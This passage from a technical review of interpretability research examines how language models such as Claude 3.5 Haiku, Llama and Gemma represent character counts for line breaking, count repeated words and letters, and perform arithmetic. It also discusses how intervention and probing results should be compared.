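This comparison is more demanding than picking the larger of two written numbers, because a line break depends on the size of the gap, down to a single character. To pick the larger number, Qwen2.5 needs only the order of the two.

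### Fitting the next word

The boundary heads act about a third of the way through the network, and the features they activate don't depend on the next word. Some later features activate only if the likely next word is too long for the line, and they make a line break more likely. Others activate if the word just fits, and they make a line break less likely.

Gurnee and colleagues averaged the vectors for each number of remaining characters i and each next-token length j at about 90% of the network's depth. The two quantities vary along nearly perpendicular directions. A word fits if i − j is zero or more, so a plane can separate "continue" from "break". In the aluminum example, i − j is 8 − 10 = −2, which is on the "break" side. With "tin" and a full stop, it would be 8 − 5 = 3, and the word would fit.

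On real text, the plane achieved an AUC of 0.91. Given a random position with a line break and a random position without one, it scores the one with the break higher 91% of the time. Some of the errors occur because Haiku predicted a different word from the one that followed. A swap could test whether Haiku itself places line breaks this way. If it does, giving the "tin" prompt the next-word length of "aluminum", without changing the predicted word, should produce a line break.

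Haiku's decision whether to break the line seems to depend on the most likely next word. Gurnee and colleagues tested whether it instead considers every possible word and gives the line break the combined probability of those too long to fit. They compared its predictions at the end of a line with those for the same text without line breaks. The two distributions were quite different, which counts against this mechanism. Gurnee and colleagues also expect words of several tokens to require something more complicated than the plane.

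### Why the curve has ripples

One dimension would not be enough for the model to distinguish neighbouring counts. Placing 150 counts at equal steps along a straight line requires either very small steps or very long vectors. Long vectors don't help much, because the model rescales its vectors before each layer uses them. After rescaling, a straight line covers at most half a circle, which leaves 1.2 degrees for each count.

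The other reason is that a model can't rotate a single coordinate. If the count and the width were each represented on a straight line, a head comparing them would in effect multiply them. A count of 42 and a width of 50 give the same product, 2,100, as a count of 20 and a width of 105, but 8 characters remain in the first case and 85 in the second. For a fixed width, the product grows with the count and has no peak near the end of the line.

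At the other extreme, the model could give each of the 150 counts its own perpendicular direction. This would take up 150 dimensions of the residual stream. It would also make 42 as different from 43 as from 120, so a small error in the count would produce an unrelated vector. Using about six dimensions is a compromise that gives nearby counts similar vectors and keeps distant ones easy to tell apart.

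The compromise produces ripples. Suppose 150 counts lie on a closed loop, and each should be similar only to its closest neighbours. One can write this narrow peak of similarity as a sum of many waves. With only five dimensions, the best approximation keeps a constant and the two slowest waves, each of which needs a sine and a cosine. If the peak is very narrow, all of these have nearly equal strength, and the similarity of two counts at a distance d becomes

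[1 + 2cos(2πd/150) + 2cos(4πd/150)] / 5

| Distance between two counts | Similarity |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 15 | 0.65 |
| 30 | 0 |
| 45 | −0.25 |
| 60 | 0 |
| 75 | 0.20 |

Similarity falls below zero and then rises again, whereas ideally it would stay at zero. Gurnee and colleagues call this ringing and found it in Haiku's average vectors, the probes and the features. Geometrically, the curve bends back and forth. The researchers simulated 100 points on a sphere in six dimensions, where each point attracted its six nearest neighbours on either side and repelled all the others. These points also settled into a rippled curve.

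The wave description also explains how a boundary head can slide one curve along another. Moving every count forward by ε rotates each sine-cosine pair by a fixed angle, which an attention head's weight matrices can do. Most other rippled curves would not allow this. The description is approximate for Haiku because a line has a beginning and an end and the features widen along it. Still, waves explain at most 10% less of the curve's variation than the same number of principal components, which explain as much as possible.

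Karkada and colleagues derive similar ripples from a different cause, the co-occurrence of words in text. They say their theory also explains the curves that Gurnee and colleagues found. But a character count does not appear as a word in the text, so a model could not learn its position from co-occurrences. For character counts, the more plausible cause is the need to fit many distinguishable values into a few dimensions.

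### Character sequences that disrupt the count

If counting starts from the last line break, anything that draws the counting heads' attention away from it should disrupt the count. Gurnee and colleagues examined what else these heads do in ordinary text and found that, in the change logs of the software tool git, some of them attend to the characters @@, which mark a point where it makes sense to restart the count.

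The researchers then inserted @@ into the aluminum prompt while keeping the line length the same. The heads attended to @@ as well as to the line break, and the model no longer reliably predicted a break before "aluminum". The effect also appeared when they asked the model directly which of two lines was shorter. If the text after @@ was longer than the other line, the model chose the other line as the shorter one.

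Most of the 180 two-character sequences tested at the same positions lowered the probability of a line break only moderately, and a line break usually remained the top prediction. A few sequences, including >>, }}, || and a pair of backticks, disrupted this prediction strongly. Most of these occur in code or are used to separate pieces of text. Sequences that drew more attention from the counting heads also tended to disrupt the prediction more.

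This is good evidence for the proposed mechanism, because the disruption follows from what the heads do elsewhere and would be hard to guess from the task. The link between attention and disruption across the 180 sequences is still a correlation. Restoring the heads' original attention after inserting @@ would show whether the shift in attention causes all of the disruption.

### Line breaks in open models

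Claude 3.5 Haiku's weights are not public. Sinii and Balagansky looked for the same count in open models in *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (February 2026). They wrapped 1,000 web documents at 150 characters and measured how often each model's top prediction contained a line break where one was due.

Gemma 2 models did so in 71.1–78.1% of cases and Gemma 3 models in 63.9–75.1%. Qwen3 models with at least 1.7 billion parameters scored 60.7–67.8%, but the 0.6-billion-parameter model scored 39.0%. All GPT-2 models did badly. The largest scored 19.7%, while the much smaller Pythia-410M scored 63.8%, so size alone doesn't explain the differences. Sinii and Balagansky suspect that the training text does, but they did not test this. The measure also ignores false alarms, so a model that predicted line breaks too often would score well.

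They then fitted linear probes for the number of characters since the last line break at every layer.

| Model | Line breaks predicted | Layer where the count is most readable | R² at that layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 12.3–19.7% (all sizes) | 6 | 0.363 |
| Pythia-160M | 36.1% | 3 | 0.744 |
| Pythia-410M | 63.8% | 6 | 0.724 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | – | 5 | 0.791 |
| Qwen3 8B | 62.5% | 5 | 0.852 |
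| Gemma 2 9B | 77.9% | 11 | 0.868 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 63.9–75.1% (all sizes) | 18 | 0.491 |

In Haiku, the count was almost perfectly readable after the first layers. In the open models, it was most readable at layers 3 to 18, but never as clearly as in Haiku. The average vectors for each count again form smooth curves, and three dimensions capture at least 93.9% of their variation in every model except GPT-2. Sparse autoencoders for Llama and Gemma 2 also contain features that respond to particular stretches of the line, such as a Llama feature that peaks near character 62.

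Sinii and Balagansky describe their probes as correlational, and the results in the table support that caution. The character count is slightly more readable in Pythia-160M than in Pythia-410M, yet the smaller model predicts far fewer line breaks. Gemma 3 4B has a low R² although its family does well. Longer stretches of text also contain more tokens, so a probe that used only the number of tokens since the last line break would do quite well.

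The single width is also a problem because, if every line is 150 characters wide, the number of characters remaining is always 150 minus the count, and a probe for one also predicts the other. The deeper layers might therefore represent the result of comparing the count with the line width, rather than the count itself. Using texts of different widths, as Gurnee and colleagues did, would distinguish these possibilities.

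The same limitation affects an analysis of the curve's rotation. T-Tech, the company where both researchers work, reports that in their study the curves of Llama, Qwen and Gemma 2 complete a full turn about every 155 characters. This is close to the line width, but smooth curves often make about one turn over whatever range the data cover. Tests with other line widths are needed to show whether the models have learned anything with that period.

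### Counting repeated words

A model uses a character count to break a line but doesn't have to state it. When asked to state a count, models can fail even on short lists. Venkatesh (2026), in *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, asked five models how many times "apple" appears in a list that repeats the word ten times, separated by spaces. Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B answered correctly. Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B answered 8, and Llama-3.2-3B answered 14.

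Linear probes at the last token could nevertheless decode the number of words. In Llama-3.2-1B, their R² was above 0.99 at every layer after the embeddings. Venkatesh concludes that the model represents the correct count and that an MLP late in the network overwrites it with a fixed wrong answer.

The probes provide weaker support for this than their scores suggest. Venkatesh trained and tested them on 13 prompts that differed only in the number of repetitions, from 3 to 15. Each added word also makes the prompt longer, so the probes could have read the position of the last token, which a model represents whether or not it counts words.

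The interventions are more informative, and their results differ between the two Llama models. In the 1B model, the logit lens shows 12 before the critical MLP and 8 after it for every tested list of 8 to 15 words. The 12 does not change with the length of the list, so it is not a correct count. When Venkatesh set this MLP's output to zero, the answer for 12 or 15 words changed from 8 to 16, which is also wrong. The MLP affects the answer, but there is no sign that it blocks the correct one.

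In the 3B model, Venkatesh replaced the output of an MLP at layer 26 with its average on lists of different words. For lists of 8, 9, 10, 11, 12 and 15 apples, the model then answered 8, 9, 11, 11, 13 and 14. These answers closely track the list length, so the model must have had at least an approximate count that the MLP normally hides. But when commas, vertical bars or line breaks separated the words, the 3B model answered 10, and the same MLP favoured the correct answer. Each condition used a single prompt.

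*From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (Datta, Marreddy and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gap for counting letters in a word, such as the p's in "apple". Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 2 to 9 billion parameters performed close to chance on words containing the letter one, two or three times. Yet probes at the word's last token could read the correct count in more than 80% of cases at most layers. Here too the probe may do the counting, because each letter had its own probe, and such a probe can add up the p's itself if the vector contains the word's spelling.

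Using the logit lens, they also found that the last layers move probability away from the correct number. In Qwen2.5-3B, which nearly always answers 1, the final layer raises the probability of the model's preferred answer by about 30%. Patching gave some support for this finding, since one attention head in the last layer made the answer worse when they replaced its activation with one from a prompt with the right answer. But no head stood out as carrying information about the letters to the end of the prompt.

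Experimenters cannot always change a count that a probe can read. Shan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations*, asked Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-E4B to count records scattered through a long text. At the end of each record, a linear probe could read how many had appeared so far, with an R² of 0.91 in Qwen and 0.83 in Gemma. Pushing the vector at the last record along the probe's direction did not reliably raise or lower the answer. By contrast, *The Count Is There, but Misaligned* (2026) reports that moderate pushes along probe directions improved counting in InternVL2-1B, a small model for images and text, while pushes in random directions made it worse.

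Shan and colleagues' records suggest one reason such counts are hard to use. The average vectors for successive counts lie close to a low-dimensional curve, as in line breaking, but individual vectors scatter widely around it. In Qwen, assigning each vector to the nearest average identified the right count from ten possibilities only 46% of the time. When the model first listed the records in written reasoning, the same method, applied at the end of each listed item, was right 98% of the time.

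## Calculation or retrieval from memory

Calculation can involve retrieval from memory. Someone who adds 17 and 35 on paper recalls that 7 + 5 is 12 and then follows a procedure to carry the 1. For a language model, the question is how large the remembered pieces are and how the model combines them. De Leeuw (2025) notes in *Semantic Deception* that earlier research supports both memorization and generalization.

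*Learning to Execute* (2014) raised this question about a network that predicted the output of short programs. The paper names two shortcuts the network might have used for addition. The network could have added each column and ignored carries, or it could have memorized all sums of two-digit numbers and built longer sums from them. The researchers did not know how heavily their network relied on memory, and they suggested testing it on problems very different from its training examples.

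### Four possibilities

- Stored answers: the model has memorized "17 + 35 = 52" as a fact.
- Stored pieces: it has memorized small sums such as 6 + 9 and combines them.
- Partial rules: many neurons each recognize a simple pattern and favour the answers that fit it.
- A general procedure: it applies the same steps to all numbers, as in column addition or the Clock algorithm.

| | New problems | Typical errors | Interventions |
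|---|---|---|---|
| Stored answers | Fails if the problem was not in the training text | More frequent for rare problems | Removing one answer affects one problem |
| Stored pieces | Succeeds if it knows the pieces | One wrong digit | Replacing 6 + 9 with 9 + 9 changes the last digit wherever the model uses that piece |
| Partial rules | Succeeds if enough rules apply | Numbers that fit most of the rules | Removing a rule harms the problems it covers |
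| General procedure | Succeeds up to some length | Unrelated to how common the problem is | Disabling a step harms all problems that need it |

Operand swaps do not distinguish these four possibilities. If a model is given 17 + 35 and a researcher changes the 17 to 21 inside it, the model should answer 56 under all of them, because a model that retrieves stored answers can look up 21 + 35.

### Rules in single neurons

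In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin and colleagues argue that language models do arithmetic with partial rules. They worked mainly with Llama3-8B and bare prompts such as "226 − 68 =". They used activation patching to look for a circuit, a small set of components that accounts for the model's answers. Besides the MLPs, six attention heads were enough for addition, subtraction and division, while multiplication needed 20. When they replaced everything outside the circuit with average activations, its faithfulness was between 0.90 and 0.98, though a high score doesn't guarantee a correct answer. Naganna and colleagues later used the same measure for neurons shared across formats.

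The researchers next ranked the MLP neurons at the last token from layer 16 onward. For each operation, the top 200 neurons in each layer (about 1.5% of the layer) were enough for high faithfulness. They plotted each neuron's activation for all pairs of operands and found several types of patterns.

| Kind of rule | Example |
|---|---|
| Range | The result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180 |
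| Remainder | Both operands of an addition leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 5 |
| Digit pattern | The sum has a 6 in the tens place |
| Identical operands | A number minus itself, which favours the answer 0 |
| Several results | A division gives one of a few unrelated results, such as 4, 5 or 7 |

Some neurons respond to both operands and directly favour matching answers. Others respond to one operand and pass information to later layers. The neurons' labels are approximate. For example, one subtraction neuron is labelled "divisible by 8", but the ten answers it favours most, including 192, 384 and 576, are all multiples of 16.

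To label a neuron, the researchers listed the problems that a rule covers and an equal number of problems on which the neuron was most active. They gave the neuron the rule's label if the two lists overlapped by at least 60%. For neurons that favour answers directly, they also took into account how much the neuron supported the correct answer. By this standard, 91% of the top neurons follow at least one rule. The test is strict for narrow rules but weak for broad ones, because two unrelated lists would overlap by about 50% if the rule covered half of all problems, as "the first operand is even" does.

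### 226 − 68 by rules

The correct answer is 158. The first rule in the table below belongs to a neuron in layer 24, and the other three illustrate types that Nikankin and colleagues found.

| Rule for the result | 158 | 168 | 258 | 153 | 157 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between 150 and 180 | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Even | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| Remainder of 3 when divided by 5 | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
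| 5 in the tens place | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Rules that fit | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

Each neuron slightly raises the logits of all answers that fit its rule. Only 158 fits all four rules, so its logit rises the most. If one rule fails, the model may output a similar wrong answer, such as 168 or 258.

Nikankin and colleagues describe these neurons as memorized heuristics, but applying a rule about the result also involves calculation. For example, whether 226 − 68 is between 150 and 180 depends on both operands. A Llama neuron could detect this range for operands a and b if one of the two values it multiplies grew with a − b − 150 and the other with 180 − (a − b), since these expressions are both positive only when a − b is inside the range. Such a neuron would have stored the range's two boundaries without storing the individual answers between them.

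### Removing the rules

Nikankin and colleagues tested the rules by setting neurons to zero. When they zeroed all neurons with a given rule, accuracy on problems covered by that rule fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, and accuracy on other problems fell less.

In a second test, removing neurons whose rules applied to a given problem reduced accuracy much more than removing equally many whose rules did not apply. This control is weak, because a neuron whose rule does not apply is mostly inactive, and setting an inactive neuron to zero changes little. The tests show that the labels predict which neurons the model needs for a problem, but not that the neurons work independently, since removing parts of a coordinated procedure could have the same effect.

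Llama3-8B's errors do not seem to come from missing rules. Among 50 correct and 50 incorrect answers, the problems it got wrong had more applicable neurons on average, but those neurons together gave the correct answer slightly less support.

To see how the rules develop, the researchers examined saved versions of Pythia-6.9B from training steps 23,000 to 143,000. The final set of neurons formed gradually. At each stage, the neurons that remained at the end of training accounted for an average of 79% of the effect of all rule neurons. Removing 25 applicable neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every stage, so the researchers found no sign that the rules had replaced an older method.

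The analysis could not detect memorization before training step 23,000, the first checkpoint with reasonable accuracy. Pythia is also a poor stand-in for Llama3-8B because, on operands up to 300, it solves only 30% of additions and 4% of subtractions, while Llama3-8B solves 97% and 96%.

Yan interprets the order in which information becomes readable in Llama-3-8B-Instruct as evidence of a structured procedure. But partial rules can also produce such an order, because neurons that respond to one operand pass information to later neurons.

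### 36 + 59 in Claude 3.5 Haiku

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes a mixture of stored pieces and approximate rules in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers used the method from a companion paper, *Circuit Tracing*, which replaces the model's MLPs with a network of more interpretable features. The network had 30 million features, only a few of which are active at once, and the researchers traced how these features affect one another and the answer.

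For 36 + 59, they found two parallel paths:

- Rough size: a feature for adding a number near 36 to one near 60 activates a feature for sums near 92.
- Last digit: a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 activates a feature for sums ending in 5.

The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, the correct answer. The rough estimate can be off by up to four in either direction without changing the result, and the model doesn't need a separate carry.

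Lindsey and colleagues compare the features for pairs of last digits to a lookup table. A table of one-digit sums has only 100 entries, and the model can use each entry for many problems. The 6 + 9 feature is active even where the text contains no plus sign. In a table of astronomical measurements, for example, one period starts at minute 6, and the previous ones lasted 38 to 39 minutes. The feature is active where the model predicts the end of this period, minute 45 (6 + 39).

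The feature also helps predict the year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Volume 1 appeared in 1960, so the year is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced the 6 + 9 feature with one for 9 + 9, the prediction changed to 1998. This is good evidence that the model did not simply recall the whole citation, although it comes from a single example.

The model can use the same features to compute intermediate results. In the prompt "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==", the features for 4 + 5 push the model towards answering 9. Other features detect that the expression continues, and later parts of the model use the 9 to reach 27.

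When the researchers asked Haiku how it had found 95, it described the school method: add 6 and 9, carry the 1, then add the tens. When they analyzed how it had produced 95 in that conversation, they found the same two paths as before. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition from explanations in its training text, while its own method developed separately. Haiku's account is only partly wrong, since the model does combine 6 and 9. A carry is also hard to rule out entirely, because the traced features capture only part of the computation. The researchers report that their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

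### Common and rare numbers

Early evidence for retrieval from memory was that models did better with common numbers. Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, studied GPT-J and two smaller models whose training text is public. They counted how often numbers occur in the text, alone or within five words of each other. They compared accuracy on problems containing the most common 10% of numbers or combinations with accuracy on problems containing the least common 10%. The table shows the results for GPT-J with two solved examples in the prompt.

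| | Addition | Multiplication |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 88.2% | 35.9% |
| Gap by frequency of the first operand | 16.8 points | 77.6 points |
| Gap by frequency of both operands together | 21.7 points | 79.3 points |
| Gap by frequency of first operand and answer together | 21.9 points | 89.9 points |

The gaps do not prove that the model had stored the answers. Common numbers tend to be small or round, which makes multiplication easier by almost any method. A model may also learn less accurate vectors for rare numbers and then make mistakes when it calculates with them. The much smaller gap for addition suggests that GPT-J had a more general method for it. The gap was also very small when the model converted decades to years, which only requires adding a zero.

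### Digits replaced by letters

Yan, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Truly Grasp Addition?*, tested whether models can add in an unfamiliar notation. (The first author is not the Yan who probed Llama 3.) They replaced each digit with a letter, so that 17 + 35 = 52 became dy + iv = va. The prompt listed the sums of all pairs of letters, explained column addition and included two solved examples.

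| Model | Accuracy with digits | Accuracy with letters |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99.8% | 7.5% |
| GPT-4o | 93.4% | 9.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 98.9% | 16.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with reasoning | 99.2% | 56.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.0% | 0.6% |

Yan and colleagues conclude that models match familiar patterns instead of following rules. But the scores were low partly because the problems were long, with numbers of up to 20 digits. A model that got each column right 88% of the time would solve only about 8% of 20-digit problems. In one experiment, Qwen2.5-7B solved 55% of problems written in letters when each number had up to three letters, but less than 1% when each had 18 to 20. Letter strings may also split into tokens at irregular places, which would make columns harder to align.

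The test rules out a procedure that works equally well in any notation, but it doesn't rule out the Clock algorithm, which needs numbers encoded as helices. There is no reason to expect the model to encode "dy" as a helix.

Fine-tuning on letter problems gave a similar result. After fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-7B solved 97% of problems with up to three letters per number, 23% of those with seven to nine, and none with more than 12. It had learned to add short strings but had not learned a procedure that worked reliably on longer ones.

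Yan and colleagues also counted cases in which a model solved A + B but not B + A. For Qwen2.5-7B, they found 7,442 among 50,000 pairs, using the less random of two sampling settings and the looser of two criteria. But a model with 83% accuracy that erred at random would produce about 0.83 × 0.17 × 50,000 ≈ 7,050 such cases. The count is therefore weak evidence against a general procedure, because a general procedure with random errors would produce a similar number.

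### Removing rarely used weights

In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) removed weights associated with memorized text from OLMo-2 7B and tested which other abilities suffered. They found these weights by estimating curvature, which measures how sharply the model's prediction error rises when the weights change in a given direction. Directions that matter only for a few memorized passages have lower average curvature than directions that matter for many texts, because changing the weights along them has little effect on the error for most texts.

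For each weight matrix W, they found the main directions vⱼ in its inputs and uᵢ in the gradients at its output. They then rewrote the matrix as

W = Σ Cᵢⱼ·uᵢ·vⱼᵀ

where Cᵢⱼ is the size of each component. If μⱼ and λᵢ are the strengths of the two directions, the estimated curvature is λᵢ × μⱼ. Merullo and colleagues kept the components with the highest curvature until they accounted for 60% of the total, and removed the rest. They did this in the MLPs of three late layers.

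| Ability | Performance left after the edit |
|---|---|
| Reciting memorized text | 3–16% |
| Arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Recalling facts | 74–86% |
| Answering from a text in the prompt | 93–99% |
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |

In one word problem, the edit damaged the calculation but not the reasoning around it. The edited model wrote the same steps as the original but calculated 20 + 80 + 160 as 220 instead of 260.

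Merullo and colleagues suggest that the model may have memorized arithmetic problems or need specialized directions for precise calculation. The experiment cannot distinguish these explanations. Little ordinary text requires addition, so even a general addition mechanism could have low average curvature. The researchers acknowledge that the removed weights might contain a precise structure such as the helix.

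Their comparison method, which learned to switch off individual weights to suppress memorized passages, also suggests that recitation and arithmetic are partly separate. It reduced exact recitation of web text to 6% but preserved about 90% of the model's performance on grade-school word problems, compared with 66% after the curvature edit. However, the model could still recite 60% of a set of famous quotations.

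### More problems than stored answers

For small numbers, a model has enough room to store every answer. There are 500,500 additions of non-negative whole numbers with a sum below 1,000. At ten bits each, the answers would take up less than a megabyte, while Llama3-8B has eight billion weights. The training text would have to contain nearly all of these problems, though, and the model would have to memorize them.

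Models cannot rely on stored answers to whole problems when the numbers are large, because there are too many of them. There are about 8 × 10¹⁹ pairs of ten-digit numbers, far more than any training text could contain, yet Qwen2.5-7B solved 79% of the ten-digit additions in Yan and colleagues' test. But they prompted the model to think step by step, so it could have split each problem into small sums whose answers it had memorized.

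A model can also solve new problems without written steps. After Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2-XL, it solved nearly all additions it had not seen in training. It must have learned something that applies across problems, whether stored pieces, partial rules or a general procedure.

### Rules as parts of a rotation

Nikankin and colleagues argue that Fourier features give only a partial view of arithmetic. Kantamneni and Tegmark instead attribute addition to the Clock algorithm, and both groups studied GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B. Their accounts overlap more than the contrast between rules and an algorithm suggests, because a neuron that detects a remainder is itself a combination of waves. For a whole number n and a remainder r after division by 5, the expression

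[1 + 2cos(2π(n − r)/5) + 2cos(4π(n − r)/5)] / 5

is 1 if n has that remainder and 0 otherwise. For r = 3, it gives 1 for 158 and 0 for 159. The waves have periods of 5 and 2.5, both of which Zhou and colleagues found in GPT-2-XL. Similarly, a neuron for even numbers has a period of 2, and one for a particular last digit repeats every ten numbers. Range neurons provide the rough size that the helix represents with its line and its slow wave.

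Partial rules can also perform the rotation in the Clock algorithm. A sum leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 5 if its operands' remainders are 0 and 4, 1 and 3, 2 and 2, 3 and 1, or 4 and 0. The Llama3-8B neuron that responds when both remainders are 2 covers one of these five cases. Neurons covering all 25 pairs of remainders would together perform every rotation on the period-5 circle. The trigonometric identities give the same result with four products of sines and cosines. The neurons that Feucht and colleagues grouped by period combine remainders in a similar way.

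The method of analysis can make a calculation by rotation look like retrieval from a lookup table. Lindsey and colleagues' replacement network is designed to keep few features active at once, so it may divide a smooth circle into separate features for individual digits. A similar method divided Haiku's continuous curve for character counts into ten overlapping ranges.

The accounts still differ, because the Clock algorithm treats all positions on a circle alike, whereas a collection of rules can cover some remainders well and others poorly. The helix also has no component for some rules, such as those for identical operands or for remainders after division by 7, 11 or 13. These rules may matter more for other operations, since the helix explained multiplication and division less well than addition.

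For addition, researchers could test whether the neurons for each period cover all remainders with similar strength. If so, the neurons jointly perform a rotation, even if each one seems to implement a separate rule. If not, the model should make more mistakes on sums with poorly covered remainders. Nikankin and colleagues found neurons that fail to respond to some of the problems their rules cover, but other neurons may compensate.

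## How far intervention results can be compared

When researchers swap the result of an addition, Llama-3.1-8B writes the expected number in 96.6% of cases, while Gemma 4 does so in 69.3% to 86.2%. Much of that gap could come from the scoring, because Llama writes the answer as one token, while Gemma 4 writes each digit separately and must get them all right. If errors on the two digits of an answer were independent, Gemma 4's scores would correspond to 83–93% accuracy per digit.

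Chance levels differ even more. When Alpaca gives a yes-or-no answer about a price, interventions on random directions score about 50%, so a score of 90% is less than twice the baseline. Levy and Geva's digit edits succeed 10–15% of the time, but that is at least a hundred times the rate for a random number.

Success rates also depend on the choice of prompts, and studies usually keep only pairs in which the model solves both. GPT-J solves 80.5% of two-digit additions, so if its mistakes are independent, it solves both prompts in about 65% of random pairs. A swap that works in 95% of those pairs and in no others would score 95% with this filter and 62% without it.

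IIA scores also have sampling error, because researchers can rarely test every pair of inputs. As *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) notes, they estimate IIA from randomly sampled inputs. With 512 test pairs, a score near 60% has a margin of error of about four percentage points either way. The 61.7% and 63.8% that Feucht and colleagues obtained for the two operands of an addition are therefore hardly different.

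### One set of outputs, three rankings

Suppose a researcher tries three swaps on 17 + 35, each meant to transfer the result of 21 + 42. Without a swap, the model gives 52 a probability of 80% and 63 a probability of 0.1%. On the donor prompt, 21 + 42, these probabilities are reversed. The outputs below are invented.

| | Swap A | Swap B | Swap C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of 63 | 45% | 30% | 0.1% |
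| Probability of 52 | 40% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Model's top answer | 63 | 62 | 12 |
| Exact answer | success | failure | failure |
| Shift in logit difference (0 to 1) | 0.51 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Stolfo and colleagues' relative change | 225 | 189 | 400 |

A different swap scores highest on each measure. Swap C only suppresses the old answer, but it has the highest relative change because that measure divides by the new probability of 52, which is tiny. It also gets half of the full score for logit difference. If the model wrote digit by digit and the researcher scored only the first digit, swap B would count as a success, since 62 and 63 both begin with 6.

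Small denominators also affect real results. Zhang and Nanda repeated the GPT-J arithmetic experiment and, with the relative measure, found the same very sharp peak in the late MLPs. They traced its height mainly to division by the probability of the donor's answer in the base run, which is usually tiny, so the division magnifies the differences between layers. The peak's position is therefore more informative than its height.

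### The main results side by side

| Task (study) | Model | Quantity | Site | Measure | Score | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition (Feucht and colleagues) | Llama-3.1-8B | Result | Last token, layer 18, up to 16 directions | Exact answer | 96.6% | Held-out pairs |
| Months swapped into addition (Feucht and colleagues) | Llama-3.1-8B | Sum | Last token, layer 18 | Expected sum, or that sum plus 100 | over 60% | Never wrote a month |
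| Addition and subtraction (Juan and colleagues) | Gemma 4 | Result | Last token, layer 43, 22 directions | Every digit right | 69.3–86.2% | Random directions |
| Addition (Mueller and colleagues) | Llama-3.1-8B | Carry | Two tokens, all layers, 16 directions | Exact answer | 54% on average | About 50% for copying the donor's answer |
| Addition (Kantamneni and Tegmark) | GPT-J | First operand | Operand's token, helix with nine entries | Logit gain relative to the real vector | 86% | 74% for nine principal components |
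| Arithmetic (Stolfo and colleagues) | GPT-J | Result | Late MLPs, last token | Share of all relative changes | 40.2% | 4.4% when results are equal |
| Addition (Zhu and colleagues) | Mistral-7B | Result | Layers 14–19, one direction | Any larger answer | 73% | – |
| Adding zero (Levy and Geva) | Llama 3 8B | One digit | Layer 3, two directions | Exact answer | 10–15% | 0.1% for a random number |
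| Failed sums (Naganna and colleagues) | Llama-3-8B | Shared neurons' activations | Layer 16 onward, about 50 neurons per layer | Failures corrected | over 97% | Almost none with random neurons |
| Price range (*Interpretability at Scale*) | Alpaca | Lower-bound check | Best layer and token, 5–10% of dimensions | Yes or no | 90% | About 50% with random directions |
| Lengths with units (Sasaki and colleagues) | Qwen3-4B-Base | Number and unit differences | End of second quantity, layers 18–22 | One of two answers | 89.1% | 80.8% for converted values |
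| Line breaks (Gurnee and colleagues) | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Character count | Three early layers, six dimensions | Break or continue | Decision changed | – (one prompt) |

Most results in the table can be compared only with their own control. One comparison between studies is sound because the model, search method and measure are the same. In Llama-3.1-8B, swapping an addition's operands succeeds in over 60% of cases, while copying the donor's answer would almost never succeed. Swapping the carry succeeds in 54% of cases on average, but copying would succeed in about 50%. The search therefore found usable representations of the operands but no clear representation of the carry.

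The 73% for Mistral counts any larger answer as a success, while the 10–15% for Llama 3 counts only one exact number, so the two scores don't show that a line controls numbers better than digit circles do.

Studies' agreement on where the computed result appears in the network is more robust than any of their scores. Stolfo and colleagues replaced whole MLP outputs in GPT-J, while Feucht and colleagues swapped a few directions in Llama, but both found the result at the last token, in the second half of the network.

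### A dormant pathway

A successful swap can also mislead researchers about what the model normally uses. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows how this can happen in a toy network, where two neurons are enough to demonstrate the problem.

Suppose a model has to repeat the number 17. The residual stream carries the number straight past an MLP with two neurons. The first neuron's activation equals the number, but the output ignores it. The second is always 0, but the output would respond if it changed:

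output = 17 + 0 × first neuron + 2 × second neuron

The activations are (17, 0) for the base and (21, 0) for a donor that repeats 21. Swapping the first neuron, the second or both leaves the output at 17. Now swap only the coordinate along the diagonal (1, 1)/√2. It is 17/√2 for the base and 21/√2 for the donor, so the swap adds

(4/√2) × (1/√2, 1/√2) = (2, 2)

The activations become (19, 2), and the output is 17 + 2 × 2 = 21. The diagonal seems to hold the number, although this MLP normally contributes nothing. The prompts differ in the activation of a disconnected neuron, and the swap makes that difference affect the output through a dormant neuron.

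Makelov and colleagues looked for this in GPT-2 small. In a sentence such as "Mary and John went out, and John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". They used DAS to find two directions for the order of the names, one in an MLP's activations and one in the residual stream. In the table, a logit shift above 100% means the intervention made the model prefer the wrong name on average, as intended.

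| Swapped at the last token | Logit shift | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| Trained direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without the part the output ignores | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Trained direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without the part that three key heads ignore | 127.5% | 63.1% |

The MLP has 3,072 activations but writes to a stream of 768 dimensions, so at least three quarters of the independent directions in its activation space are inactive, meaning they can't affect the stream. Removing the inactive part of each direction eliminated most of the MLP direction's effect but little of the other direction's. Replacing the MLP's weights with random ones still left effective directions, which suggests that they arise from the geometry rather than from anything the MLP has learned.

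### The reply

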